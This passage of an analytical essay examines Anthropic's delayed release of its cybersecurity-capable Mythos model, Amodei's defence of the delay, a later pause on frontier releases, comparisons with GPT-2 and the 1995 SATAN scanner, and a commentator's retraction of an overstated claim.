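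The lack of known serious attacks using models of this kind is still weak evidence that Anthropic overestimated the danger, because attackers need time to adopt a tool, victims often don't know which tool an intruder used, and defenders had already made some repairs. If a few more years pass without such attacks, people will have good reason to think Anthropic did overestimate it. Serious attacks during that time would not be conclusive either, because later attackers will have stronger models than GLM-5.3.

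### Amodei's defence and the November pause

On 21 October, Amodei defended the delay in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic over a leaked proposal for an AI safety law. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. On Mythos, he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

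Anthropic had a lead when it delayed Mythos. According to Epoch AI's figures, Mythos Preview was four or five months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5 was, at least in cybersecurity. By late June OpenAI had a specialised model that did better on some tests, so Anthropic spent much of its lead without selling the model to the public.

How much Anthropic sacrificed is harder to establish. Amodei counts the delay from February, but developers always need some time to test a finished model, and only the nine weeks between the April announcement and the June release were openly a delay. Anthropic also planned to charge partners once their free credits ran out, at $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they sent and $125 for each million the model produced. Any gain from the publicity would also offset the lost sales, but Amodei gave no figures for the gain or the losses. Even a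 large loss would show only that the company was sincere, and the delay could still have been too long.

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. In April the company had withheld one model because of a particular skill. The broader pause fits the view that filters also determined the timing in June. It is awkward for Marcus's theory, which predicts a release, but when one comes he will be able to say that Anthropic has repeated the routine. His theory is difficult for any developer to refute because it treats both withholding and releasing as publicity.

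### Comparisons with GPT-2, and one change of mind

Few people seem to have publicly changed their minds about Mythos, and no one prominent in the 2019 dispute appears to have announced a new view of GPT-2 because of it. Commentators mostly used GPT-2 to support what they already thought. Marcus treated it as the first time an AI developer had put on the same act, while The Decoder used it to show how much better the evidence had become.

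OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2, while Anthropic still restricts the less filtered Mythos. Mythos's capabilities are not evidence about whether GPT-2 was dangerous in 2019.

Mythos bears on the argument that withholding GPT-2 was useful practice for a more dangerous model, because such a model did eventually appear. But The Decoder recounts that the industry had by then dropped staged release and relied instead on testing models and adding safeguards before selling them. Any lessons from GPT-2 may have been lost in the seven years they went unused. The most visible link between the two decisions is Clark, who helped announce GPT-2's restriction and was a senior figure at Anthropic when it restricted Mythos, though that doesn't show that his experience shaped the later decision.

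As a technology, Mythos is closer to SATAN, a program that two security researchers gave away in April 1995 to help administrators find weaknesses in their networks. *Before Mythos There Was SATAN* (Maier, 2026) discusses an essay by Louis Anslow about that release. One analyst compared it to posting automatic rifles to 5,000 random addresses, but people downloaded more than 10,000 copies within weeks and the internet survived. Anslow suggests that restricting Mythos repeats the same mistake by reserving a useful tool for a privileged few.

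Maier replies that the 1995 program only checked for weaknesses on a list, whereas Mythos can find unknown ones and write the exploits. That difference is substantial, but the 1995 program's release also showed that giving everyone a tool did not make people repair their systems. In 1996 one of the program's creators used it to survey the internet and still found thousands of sites with unfixed weaknesses. Giving selected defenders a far better tool in 2026 did not lead to quick repairs either.

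Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, made the clearest revision. In an April video he had called Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". After a critic challenged the claim, he wrote that he wished he hadn't said it. He had reasoned that Mythos could find serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, much as the best government hackers can, and that those hackers can get into almost any ordinary device. He now saw that an AI able to find flaws may not be able to combine enough of them to break in. iPhones are especially well protected, and Anthropic had not published enough to show that Mythos could take over fully updated Windows, Mac or Linux machines.

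Most of this was knowable in April, and no later test had refuted Wiblin, who blamed the mistake on working too fast. He saw a 50% chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities, but still thought AI had become a very serious matter for cybersecurity and that many organisations needed to respond. He also wanted Anthropic to widen access as soon as practical.
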